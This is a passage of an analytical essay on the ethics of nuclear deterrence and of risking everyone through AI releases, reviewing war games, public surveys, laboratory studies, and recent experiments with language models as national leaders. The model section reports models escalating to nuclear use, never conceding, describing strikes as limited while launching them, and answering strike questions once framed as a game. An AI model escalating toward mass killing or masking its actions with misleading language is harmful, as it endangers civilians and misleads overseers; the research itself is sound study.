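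Kavka was less sure. Perhaps a country could keep its weapons and put off deciding whether to use them. But if its plans and its leaders' characters made a massacre likely after an attack, he thought the country as a whole would intend one, even if no individual had decided to carry it out.

These philosophers were doing moral reasoning with the strategists' own tools. Kavka started from Schelling's observation that a person who makes threats can benefit from being irrational or having fewer options. To state the problem, he had to separate the effects of having an intention from the effects of acting on it, as strategists already did when they asked whether an enemy would believe a threat. Close analysis of threats led Gauthier to give up his defence of retaliation. This is good evidence that the tools can express moral problems, but weaker evidence about how they affect people who use them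 every day, since noticing such problems is a moral philosopher's job.

### The bishops' letter and Wohlstetter's answer

The paradox reached a larger audience in 1983, when the US Catholic bishops issued a pastoral letter on nuclear weapons. The letter attracted extensive press attention, and other denominations produced their own studies. Strategists also took it seriously. Colin Gray (1983), who had co-written the article *Victory Is Possible*, was largely critical of the second draft but thought it important enough to answer.

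The bishops condemned the use of nuclear weapons against cities but accepted nuclear deterrence, under certain conditions, while countries worked towards disarmament. Kavka pointed out that they seemed to hold three beliefs that can't all be true: that retaliation would be wrong, that deterrence by threatening it is permissible, and that nobody may intend to do wrong. He thought this was understandable because the document had to be consistent with the popes' limited approval of deterrence and acceptable to bishops who disagreed with each other.

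Albert Wohlstetter replied in *Commentary* that June. He had argued in 1964 that strategists made little use of game theory, and his reply was mostly about morality. He agreed with the bishops that no government should aim at civilians. But the bishops also opposed planning to fight a nuclear war, even in response to a nuclear attack. Such planning means aiming at the enemy's forces, which are the only targets left if a government may not aim at civilians. He thought that without such plans deterrence would be a bluff, and that the bishops had announced it publicly.

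Wohlstetter denied any deep paradox. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, he said his essay had been about confusions in the strategy dominant in the West for twenty years, which was to threaten to annihilate Soviet civil society. He proposed a form of counterforce instead, with smaller, more accurate weapons aimed at military targets away from cities. He thought this would spare bystanders and make the threat easier to believe.

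If such a response really would be morally acceptable, a country can intend it without intending a wrong, and Kavka's first paradox disappears. Whether it is acceptable depends largely on how many civilians would die. Cohn cited government estimates of 2 million to 50 million deaths for supposedly "surgical" attacks. Wohlstetter complained that the limited attacks in official studies were not designed to spare civilians, and that the targets in one study included oil refineries inside Philadelphia and Los Angeles. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that a real war would have stayed within his limits.

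Kavka considered a policy much like Wohlstetter's and saw two further difficulties. An enemy could move its most valuable military assets into cities, and a less terrible threat might not deter as well. In the example of Countries A and B, suppose A intends to hit only isolated military targets, which would kill 5 million civilians in B instead of 60 million. If the chance of an attack rises from 1% to 3%, the expected number of deaths is 0.03 × 55 million = 1.65 million, compared with 1.1 million under the threat to cities. The more humane threat saves lives on average only if it keeps the chance of an attack below 2%. Wohlstetter expected it to deter better than the threat to cities, which would make it better in every respect, but neither he nor Kavka could measure the difference in deterrence.

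### Who bears the risk

Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed with Gauthier that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. But he did not think a threat to kill civilians was legitimate, and he used two imaginary missile defences to explain why. Each can deflect half of the missiles in an attack. One can only return them to their launch sites. The other sends them to targets its owner chose in advance, in this case the enemy's cities. If the launch sites are close to the cities, both devices might kill the same number of people. Dworkin thought a country could permissibly use the device that returns the missiles but not the one that targets cities, because only the second device's owner uses the danger to civilians as a means of preventing an attack.

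The expected number of deaths is the same for both devices. Kavka accepted that their owners may have different values, since the one who targets cities could have chosen an ocean or a desert. But he thought both owners might be acting permissibly if the risk was small and the benefit large.

Dworkin also held that a government must be able to justify its threat to the people it endangers by showing that they benefit on the whole. A's threat fails this test because it raises expected deaths in B from zero to 0.6 million, even though it lowers them in A from 5 million to 0.5 million. Total expected deaths fall because A has moved some of the danger onto B's civilians, who never agreed to bear it and may have no influence over their government.

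Kavka thought the test was too strict. A quarantine can be justified even if it leaves the people confined worse off, and a society can allow cars without showing that everyone who doesn't drive is better off. Most people accept both practices even though not everyone consents to them. But the people under quarantine usually belong to the society that imposes it, and they may have voted for its government. Civilians in an enemy country have no such connection to the people who endanger them, and most of the world's population has none to an American AI company.

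### Häggström on risking everyone

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discussed consent in August 2025, before Häggström complained that Bostrom's model leaves it out. It begins with a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap to save five minutes. Anyone sensible would refuse, because the jump carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

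Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI was about to release a new model, GPT-5. He grants that the cases differ, since nobody knows the probability of catastrophe from a new model, and a useful product is worth far more than saving five minutes. But Altman would be risking eight billion lives instead of four, and unlike the driver, he had not asked the people at risk.

The taxi example doesn't cleanly test whether consent matters, because the jump is a terrible bet even for passengers who agree to it. For someone with 40 years to live, a 1% chance of death reduces life expectancy by nearly five months. Suppose instead that a passenger is having a heart attack, and that jumping the gap would raise the passenger's chance of survival from 80% to 90%, including the risk of a crash. Most people would still think that the driver should ask first and should wait if the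 passenger refuses. A surgeon also normally needs the patient's permission, which Bostrom's comparison between launching superintelligence and risky surgery leaves out.

Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's life. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely. Their report, dated 1946, nevertheless ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead without anyone asking the public, which did not know the bomb existed.

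Häggström would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance of catastrophe, because crossing a street is probably more likely than that to start a chain of events that ends in disaster. He is less comfortable with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, that means 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He gives this figure serious weight but does not treat it as a prohibition, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can lead to absurd results. He now prefers to leave future generations out of the argument, since the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

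The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the largest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. According to Häggström, Aaronson puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure for himself, but he thinks the current risk is well into double digits, far above anything he would accept. He also thinks companies should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

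Aaronson's 2% is for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each new model, because the risks add up. If every release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To keep the total at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

The risks from successive releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current training methods have a fatal flaw, and that any model with the flaw would kill everyone on release. Surviving one release would then show that the flaw wasn't there, and the total risk across all releases would stay at 2%. But each new model is more capable than the last, so a flaw that did no harm in one could be fatal in the next. The total probably lies somewhere between 2% and what it would be if the risks were independent, and a company that considers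 only its next release will not take that total into account.

### Consent when everyone is affected

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate. Häggström considers extending this rule to technologies that affect the whole world, and reports a problem raised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, because even one objector in a million would mean 8,000 vetoes. But Hansson thinks anything less than a veto isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

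Häggström concludes that medical consent is the wrong model and that AI companies need collective consent through democracy. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he saw nothing of the kind in 2025. He also thinks companies would need this consent even if nobody died, because they expect their technology to transform every part of society.

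This is more practical than a universal veto, but it changes what "consent" means. A voter who loses an election has not agreed to the winner's policy. People usually accept such results because they can vote again and because constitutions protect them from some of what a majority might do. Neither safeguard would help after extinction. It is also unclear whose election it would be. The leading AI companies are American, and Häggström wants strict regulation to begin in the United States, but Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. He wants binding international agreements to follow soon afterwards, which would give people in other countries a say if their governments answer to them.

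A moral theory can give each person a claim against being put at risk, instead of requiring their consent. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) discusses Hansson's proposal that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, though good enough reasons can override it. Knutsson doesn't rely on rights, but he agrees that larger benefits to other people are not enough to justify exposing someone to extreme suffering without their consent. The kind of benefit also matters. A driver may slightly endanger pedestrians to get a badly injured person to hospital, but not just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. By this standard, a developer who hopes to cure painful diseases has a better justification than one who hopes to make comfortable people happier, even if a model gives both benefits the same value.

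Another approach is contractualism, which roughly says that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, cites the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that on this view extinction would not be wrong if it did no involuntary harm to the interests of people alive at the time. Humanity could permissibly die out, for example, if everyone freely chose not to have children. But if a superintelligence killed everyone, its victims could obviously object. Their objection doesn't depend on the value of future generations, so someone who shares the person-affecting view in Bostrom's model can also make it.

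A small chance of extinction is harder for contractualists to address, because they usually compare individual complaints without adding them together. For someone with 40 years left, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens life expectancy by about 21 minutes, and any one person would struggle to justify rejecting a valuable technology over that loss. The 8,000 expected deaths appear only when somebody adds up everyone's risk, so a theory designed to protect individuals can be more permissive than the calculation it was supposed to limit. At a 10% risk, the same person would lose four years and have a much more serious complaint.

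### Deaths from waiting

Supporters of rapid development can reply that pausing also kills people without their consent. If superintelligence could have saved some of the people who die during a pause, they died without anyone asking whether they were willing to wait. If everyone could veto a pause as well as a launch, someone who was dying would surely veto the pause, so requiring unanimous consent would rule out both choices.

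One answer is that a pause doesn't expose these people to a new danger, because they would have died of cancer or old age even if nobody had thought of building superintelligence. Their right not to be endangered by others doesn't entitle them to a cure that puts others at risk. Similarly, a patient can refuse or ask for a drug that is risky to take, but has no right to one that might kill other people.

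This answer is stronger when the risk is 10% than when it is tiny. Knutsson's driver may put pedestrians at slight risk for an injured passenger, so a sick person's need can justify some danger to others. It also matters who prevents the cure. A government that bans something owes the dying a better explanation than a company that decides not to build it, because the company only fails to help, while the government stops other people from helping. Knutsson points out that measures against one risk often create another, so a ban needs justifying too.

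Surgery avoids much of this conflict because each patient can decide separately. A dying woman may accept a 20% risk of death on the operating table while her healthy brother refuses one of 0.1%, and the surgeon can respect both wishes. But nobody can launch a superintelligence for only one of them. Voting is one way to settle such a disagreement, but voters would need to know what they were approving, including whether a 2% risk of extinction was the risk from one model or from all of them.

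## War games, surveys and simulated crises

How much danger people accept may depend on how it is described. Critics of the nuclear strategists feared that percentages and payoffs made mass killing easier to approve. RAND produced some early evidence on this in the mid-1950s, when two of its divisions designed rival games about the Cold War. Players of one game repeatedly started nuclear wars, while players of the other never used a nuclear weapon.

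### Two games at RAND

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reconstructs both games from RAND's archives. The mathematicians hoped to turn theirs into a tool for testing Cold War strategies, so they wanted fixed rules and results that other players could reproduce. The players jointly ran 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and tracked their moves with chips and pegs on boards everyone could see. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage each other's economies and drop bombs. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted political experts to use their judgment when setting up the game but not during play. He said a player acts as "something like an analogue computer", taking in information and producing decisions.

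A table set the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack in advance, as percentages of the target's capital, population and military forces. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and a third player, representing an imaginary Middle Eastern power, then occupied both. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought the design was ridiculous and made their own game. Players acted as leaders in Washington, Moscow and Western Europe, and secretly submitted written moves to referees, who could leak a move to the other side or reject it as unrealistic. A "Committee on Nature" added famines, deaths of important people and other events outside any government's control. The social scientists ran the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round took 13 people, including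 three senior diplomats, most of a month. Herman Kahn was one of its consultants.

W. P. Davison of RAND wrote that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in classrooms and publications became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised, and they tended to judge real decisions differently afterwards. Emery argues that the game's realism made players feel the seriousness of their decisions and so engaged their moral intuitions, although the surviving records contain no explicit argument that nuclear war is immoral. In the mathematicians' game, nothing reminded players of the victims. Emery reasons that if self-interest alone explained the restraint, players of both games would have held back.

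That last step is weak because the two sets of rules gave players different reasons to hold back. In the mathematicians' table, the target of one class of attack lost 30% of its population if nobody had bombed the attacker that year or the target the year before, and 15% otherwise. A player who waited to be bombed before replying could therefore do only half as much damage, so the rules rewarded striking first. In the social scientists' game, the Soviet and European teams had to act as they thought their real governments would, and neither the Soviet Union nor any European country had ever used a nuclear weapon.

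The two games also had different players, and nobody assigned them at random. The social scientists were specialists in the countries they represented, and they had designed their game as a protest against abstraction. Emery concedes that the mathematicians' players may not have taken their game seriously, or may have wanted to see how far they could push it. Recordings of the whole two-week game might show whether they did, but RAND had no machine that could play them. The sample was also small, at four rounds. Even if each round of the social scientists' game had a 30% chance of going nuclear, there would be a 24% chance that none of the four did.

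### The MIT games

Davison took the social scientists' game to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield developed it further. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) uses declassified records to study how American officials behaved in such war games. In 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972, the diplomats, officers and civilian strategists who took part used nuclear weapons only twice. They held back even when the enemy had no nuclear weapons and when using their own would have brought a tactical advantage.

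This makes the RAND result more believable, since a game that ends in nuclear use twice in 26 rounds would produce four rounds in a row without it about 73% of the time. But MIT had no abstract game for comparison, so its record can't show that realism caused the restraint.

The players rarely argued that using nuclear weapons would be immoral. They worried about retaliation, thought conventional weapons would work better, or feared for their country's reputation and their own. But the damage to those reputations would depend partly on whether other people condemned the attack as immoral, so a moral norm can restrain even a leader who doesn't share it.

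The players may also have had moral objections that they kept to themselves. Emery cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied scientists at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They thought about the ethics of their work in private, and each was convinced that the others did not. Almost 65% of 77 participants in the MIT games described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense". After one of the two games that went nuclear, a player expressed what amounted to a moral concern about consent, finding it "sobering and disturbing" that a handful of men could decide the fate of hundreds of millions, including many in neither country.

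Cohn noticed a similar silence about ethics among defence analysts in the 1980s, and thought it helped make their planning for nuclear war possible. But in the MIT games, players who seldom mentioned morality nearly always refused to use nuclear weapons, so the way they talked did not reliably predict what they would do.

### What the public would approve

Pauly found that officials and strategists were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than other players. Surveys suggest that many members of the public would approve of a nuclear strike if it offered a military advantage. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how their government should destroy a terrorist laboratory in Syria. When nuclear and conventional attacks were equally likely to work, about a fifth preferred the nuclear one. When the nuclear attack was twice as likely to work,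 about half did. Many of those who objected mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead other countries to use nuclear weapons.

In 2017 Sagan and Valentino published a survey about a harder case, modelled on President Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima. In the scenario, the United States is fighting a ground war in Iran that it would win, but only after 20,000 more American soldiers died. It could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and killing 100,000 civilians. About 59% of respondents approved of the bombing.

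Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, varied the numbers in this story across 14 online surveys of 2,957 Americans. They randomly assigned respondents to versions in which continuing the war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers, or to versions that gave no figure for American deaths. The bomb would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in half of the surveys and 2 million in the other half.

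About 14% of respondents preferred the smaller strike to continuing the war when they saw no figure for American deaths, and 50% preferred it when the figure was 40,000. Support for the larger strike rose from about 15% to 36%. More than 20% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers.

In every version, the bomb would kill more civilians than the number of soldiers it would save, so on the figures respondents saw, someone who gave every life equal weight would never choose it. To prefer the smaller strike when 40,000 soldiers are at risk, a person has to value one American soldier more than 2.5 Iranian civilians. When only 100 soldiers are at risk, the ratio rises to 1,000 to one for the smaller strike and 20,000 to one for the larger. Slovic and colleagues also found less support for a bomb that would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than for one that would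 cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both would save 8,000 soldiers.

The larger strike would kill 20 times as many Iranians, but average support for it was only about four percentage points lower. Slovic and colleagues attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, the tendency for feelings to stop growing as the number of victims rises. If they are right, these respondents calculated too little, as defenders of expected value would predict.

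### A smaller bomb beside a larger one

Later in the survey, Slovic and colleagues gave every respondent the same three choices: continuing the ground war, killing 100,000 civilians or killing 2 million.

| Strike offered at first | Chose that strike at first | Later chose the smaller strike | Later chose the larger strike | Later chose either strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
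| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

Support for using a nuclear weapon rose by 12.4 percentage points among people who had first considered the larger strike. Some of that rise needs no psychological explanation, because a person can consistently reject a strike that kills 2 million and accept one that kills 100,000. The 7.8-point gap between the two groups is the best measure of the effect of considering the larger strike first, because the groups were alike at the start and were choosing from the same list by the end.

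In their written explanations, many respondents called the smaller strike the lesser evil. One hated thinking this way but said "it's kind of like a bargain". Kahn had argued that people must compare disasters to choose the smaller one. Here the comparison led some people to choose a disaster they could have avoided altogether, because the ground war was still an option. A president whose advisers offer a range of nuclear options could be in the same position.

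The comparison had the opposite effect on a few respondents. After seeing both death tolls together, 59 people who had wanted to bomb Iran chose the ground war instead. One explained that the soldiers on both sides "know what they've signed up for", while the civilians had no such choice.

Respondents who thought it important that killing 100,000 people is better than killing 2 million were about 46 percentage points more likely to choose the smaller strike. This is weaker evidence than the gap between the two groups, because respondents rated its importance after choosing and may have been justifying their choice. Those who took a punitive view on most of eight questions, on subjects such as the death penalty and belief in Hell, were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those who took one on at most one question.

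Most of the people who wanted to use the bomb had not set morality aside. About 65% of them thought their choice was virtuous, compared with about 70% of those who consistently chose the ground war. The surveys are a problem for Emery's explanation of the RAND games, in which emotion led to restraint. Naming the number of American soldiers who would die seems to have aroused protective feelings that made people readier to bomb Iran. Women were more likely than men to support a strike in every version that gave a figure for American deaths, and less likely when there was no figure. Emotion may restrain people when they think about the bomb's victims, but make them readier to use it when they think about their own side's soldiers.

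### Language models as national leaders

The surveys were better experiments than the RAND games, but they took place online and nobody's career or country was at stake. Researchers have recently run similar crises with AI language models. They can repeat the same crisis thousands of times with one sentence changed, and the model has no memory of earlier runs, so the effect of that sentence is easier to see.

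Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

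At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of its one game against itself, so a single case changes a model's percentage by about 7 points.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
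| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

According to Payne, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and this took GPT-5.2 to all-out war twice. Some of the paper's footnotes, however, describe those two cases as GPT-5.2's own choices. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

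GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons one of the six times it played a side in a game without a deadline, and all eight times it played one in a game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 used language about sparing civilians while starting a nuclear campaign, describing the several strikes it ordered as "strictly limited to military targets". The players at MIT, by contrast, had shown restraint without using moral language.

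Payne's game gave the leaders personalities, histories and detailed crises, so by Emery's account it should have encouraged restraint, at least in human players. Perhaps realism restrains only players who can feel dread. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped Kennedy and Khrushchev step back in 1962. But the game also resembled the mathematicians' in that one side always won, and a model that held back while its opponent took territory would lose.

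### One decision at a time

Models looked far more restrained when researchers asked them for a single recommendation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, half of them about whether to escalate a crisis. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but threatening to use them 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

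GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't explain the whole contrast. Part of it comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If each of those roughly 31 decisions had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, nearly half of the games would include one. The large remaining gap between half and 95% probably reflects the pressure of an opponent who keeps escalating and the need to win.

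Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of wording. They added two sentences to some scenarios, one saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Three models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The other five did not change significantly. The country the model was advising mattered more. Across all eight models, 31% of answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use when the country was North Korea, compared with 10% when it was the United States. This difference may reflect real differences in how the two governments talk about their weapons.

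The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer on all five attempts at a crisis question in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Researchers who ask each question once could easily mistake this randomness for an effect of the wording.

Calling the decision a game can affect whether models answer at all. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a contest in which only one country has nuclear weapons and nobody can retaliate. Several models refused to answer when the experimenters asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. This is close to what critics of war-gaming feared, though a model's refusal may come from a rule about dangerous topics rather than a judgment that the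 strike would be wrong. Jensen and colleagues also report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

### Reminding models about ethics

*To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave differently when reminded of moral considerations missing from their reasoning. The study used the computer game *Civilization V*, in which nuclear weapons are one option among dozens and players also manage science, trade and diplomacy. A model sets how readily its side may use nuclear weapons, on a scale from 0 to 100, and separate software moves the armies. The researchers took 130 tense moments from games in which a model had raised this setting and replayed them with 13 models, three times for each version of the instructions.

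With the original instructions, the models turned the dial up by between 0.4 and 7.4 points on average. Most never mentioned ethics in their reasoning, and the highest rate for any model was 3.6%. A general request to consider the ethical impact of decisions had little effect, but adding a sentence about the catastrophic harm that nuclear weapons do to civilians and the environment lowered the dial by an average of 9.5 points. Even then, only about 28% of the models' reasoning contained ethical terms.

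Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to a loss of moral attention. As Chen and colleagues note, other researchers have found that models reason competently about ethical dilemmas presented as such, but here the models rarely raised ethics unprompted. However, the study doesn't show that strategic calculation crowded out ethics. To test that, the researchers would have had to vary how much calculating the models did, for example by replaying the same moments without most of the figures about armies and economies.

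Ethical reasoning often didn't change the decision even when it appeared. In 880 examples that the researchers examined closely, models that treated the reminder as an order set the dial about 30 points lower, other things being equal, and those that treated it as one constraint among several set it about 14 points lower. Models that described their situation as critical set it about 21 points higher. A model that obeys an order to consider civilians may only be following instructions, and Chen and colleagues say they couldn't reliably distinguish that from moral judgment.

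Each model normally saw the written reasons for its side's previous decision, which a different model had often produced. Removing those reasons lowered the dial by about 7 points, almost as much as the ethical reminder did, and made the models less likely to describe the situation as a crisis. Telling the models that "this is NOT A GAME" and that their actions had real effects did not reduce escalation overall. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash turned the dial down by 22.5 points with the ethical reminder alone, but by only 3.1 when it was also told that the situation was real. Believing this may make a model more careful about victims while also making the danger to its own side seem more urgent.

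In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had more success with a simpler game. The game came from a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which eight simulated nations chose from 27 actions over 14 days. All five models tested in that study tended to escalate. Elbaum and Panter used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran the game ten times for each change they made. They scored every action, from −2 for peace talks or disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack.

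| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.37 | |
| Plan for goals while limiting unwanted enemy reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make the model's answers much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Write down private thoughts about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear attacks disappeared when the model was instructed to reflect on de-escalation, but they were already rare, with about six across the ten unchanged games. The instruction also indicated what kind of answer the user wanted, so the result doesn't show that reflection by itself makes a model more peaceful. Reducing randomness worked nearly as well, without any mention of peace or anyone's welfare. A model whose actions vary less will less often choose the rare, extreme ones that dominate the score.

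### From models to human planners

These experiments show that how a crisis is presented can change a model's decisions even when the military facts stay the same, but they are much weaker evidence about people. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that a war game is a way of studying human judgment, so a game between models provides data only about models. Human players bring their careers, habits and knowledge of how institutions work, and afterwards they can discuss why they acted as they did. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

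Little research directly compares models with humans. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That game offered no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' recommendations, and they say experts would probably disagree among themselves.

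Panda and Reddie suggest that models escalate partly because of their training data. Schelling, Kahn and other strategists wrote a great deal about threats and resolve, but much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing their threats, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on published texts would learn the threats without the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different collections of strategic writing.

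The experiments matter more directly if officials use models as advisers. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but Jensen and colleagues point out that models could still shape the options those humans see. In the Iran surveys, people became more willing to accept a nuclear strike after considering a worse one that most of them rejected. A model that regularly includes a nuclear threat among the options might influence a leader in the same way, even if the leader never takes its advice.

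## Laboratory studies of calculation and moral attention

The simulated crises differed in many ways at once, and no comparison between them varied only how much arithmetic the players did. Psychologists have run experiments that vary only the amount of arithmetic, but their participants were dividing small sums of money rather than planning wars.

### Arithmetic before a money game

Wang, Zhong and Murnighan (2014), in *The social and ethical consequences of a calculative mindset*, ran five experiments on whether calculating makes people overlook the social and moral side of what they do next. In each of the first four, some participants did a calculation task while others did a comparable task without calculation. Everyone then played a game that seemed unrelated to the task.

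In one of these games, the Dictator Game, a player gets $10 and decides how much of it, if any, to give to an anonymous partner. *Number Crunching May Make People More Selfish* (Association for Psychological Science, 2014) describes the first experiment, in which undergraduates read either an economics tutorial on valuing investments or a short history of the industrial revolution. Those who read the tutorial were more than three times as likely to keep the whole $10. In the second experiment, players could get more money by lying to another player, and those who had calculated lied twice as often. These ratios don't show how large the increases were, since a threefold difference could mean a rise from 5% to 16% or from 25% to 80%.

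Ordinary maths problems from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, had the same kind of effect as an economics tutorial, which might make people think about profit even without any arithmetic. Chen-Bo Zhong told the Rotman School of Management that calculations seemed to encourage unethical behaviour "whether related to money or not". Wang and colleagues also tried to weaken the effect by having participants choose family photographs first. Those participants kept slightly less money, but the difference was not statistically significant.

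The last experiment tested whether weaker emotions and more utilitarian judgments explained the effect. Utilitarianism is an odd explanation for keeping the money. The two players have $10 between them however the first one divides it, so someone who counts both people's interests equally has no reason to take everything. If calculation had this effect, it made people more selfish, not more impartial. Critics of the nuclear strategists mostly worried instead about people who weigh millions of strangers' lives without feeling anything.

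What people count also seems to matter. Vohs (2013) describes a field experiment at a farmers' market in which vendors who had handled dirty banknotes then cheated customers, while those who had handled clean ones gave fair value. In laboratory games, participants who had counted dirty money tended to be selfish, while those who had counted clean money or dirty paper played fairly. All the game participants had counted something, so counting can't explain the difference.

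Careful thought in general does not make people less honest. Kellogg School of Management (2011) reports an experiment in which people could tell the truth or lie for their own benefit. Among those who thought for three minutes, or exchanged an email with a stranger who planned to be honest, 84% told the truth, compared with 53% of those who chose immediately or heard from a stranger who planned to be selfish. Wang and colleagues call calculation "a special kind of deliberation", and their result and this one can both be right if people who stop to think usually consider more than their winnings.

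### Business decisions and ethical decisions

Calculation might also crowd out morality by changing what kind of decision people think they are making. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) reported three studies of surveillance and penalties. In the first two, people cooperated less under weak penalties than under none. The second study suggested that this was because penalties led people to see the decision as a business one rather than an ethical one. The third supported the idea that people consider a penalty's strength when they see the decision in one of these ways but not the other.

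Suppose a factory could stop releasing a toxic gas by spending $10,000. With no penalty, the manager might spend the money because poisoning the neighbours is wrong. If the government introduces a $1,000 fine, the manager may start comparing the two figures and keep polluting. This is a problem for Tan's proposal to make AI developers pay for the risks they impose, because a small penalty could lead them to treat a moral limit as a price. The danger is smaller if a company already treats releasing a model as a business decision.

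Discussions of this research often cite more dramatic figures. The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011) quotes Ann Tenbrunsel as saying that more than 94% of people behaved ethically when they saw a decision through an ethical frame, but only about 44% did when they saw it through a business frame. She was discussing the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had recommended postponing the launch, but managers at the contractor went ahead after someone asked them to make a "management decision".

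The quotation comes from Tenbrunsel and Bazerman's June 2011 essay on the disaster. The quoted passage doesn't identify a study or give a sample size. The figures probably describe the participants in the 1999 research, who classified their own decisions. If so, the figures can't show that the frame caused the behaviour. Suppose the frame changes nobody's behaviour, and of 100 people, 69 have already decided to cooperate and 31 have decided not to. If 47 of the cooperators and 3 of the others call the decision ethical, and everyone else calls it a business decision, then the cooperation rate is 94% (47 of 50) in the "ethical" group and 44% (22 of 50) in the "business" group.

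In *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception*, Schweitzer, DeChurch and Gibson (2005) had 111 pairs of people negotiate in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with seven possible moves, and coded how each person saw the conflict and whether they used deception. The study is open to the same objection, because competitive people may be more likely both to see the conflict as a contest and to lie.

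Experiments that give the same game different names avoid this problem. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, cite research in which players were less generous in a "Wall Street" game than in a "community" game with identical payoffs. They think such labels can cause ethical fading, in which other features of a situation mask its ethical side, so that people act against their own values without noticing. Critics of the strategists feared something very similar. However, a label also affects what players expect from each other. Someone willing to cooperate with a cooperative partner may defect in the "Wall Street" game out of caution, without any loss of moral attention.

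### What happened when researchers assigned the frame

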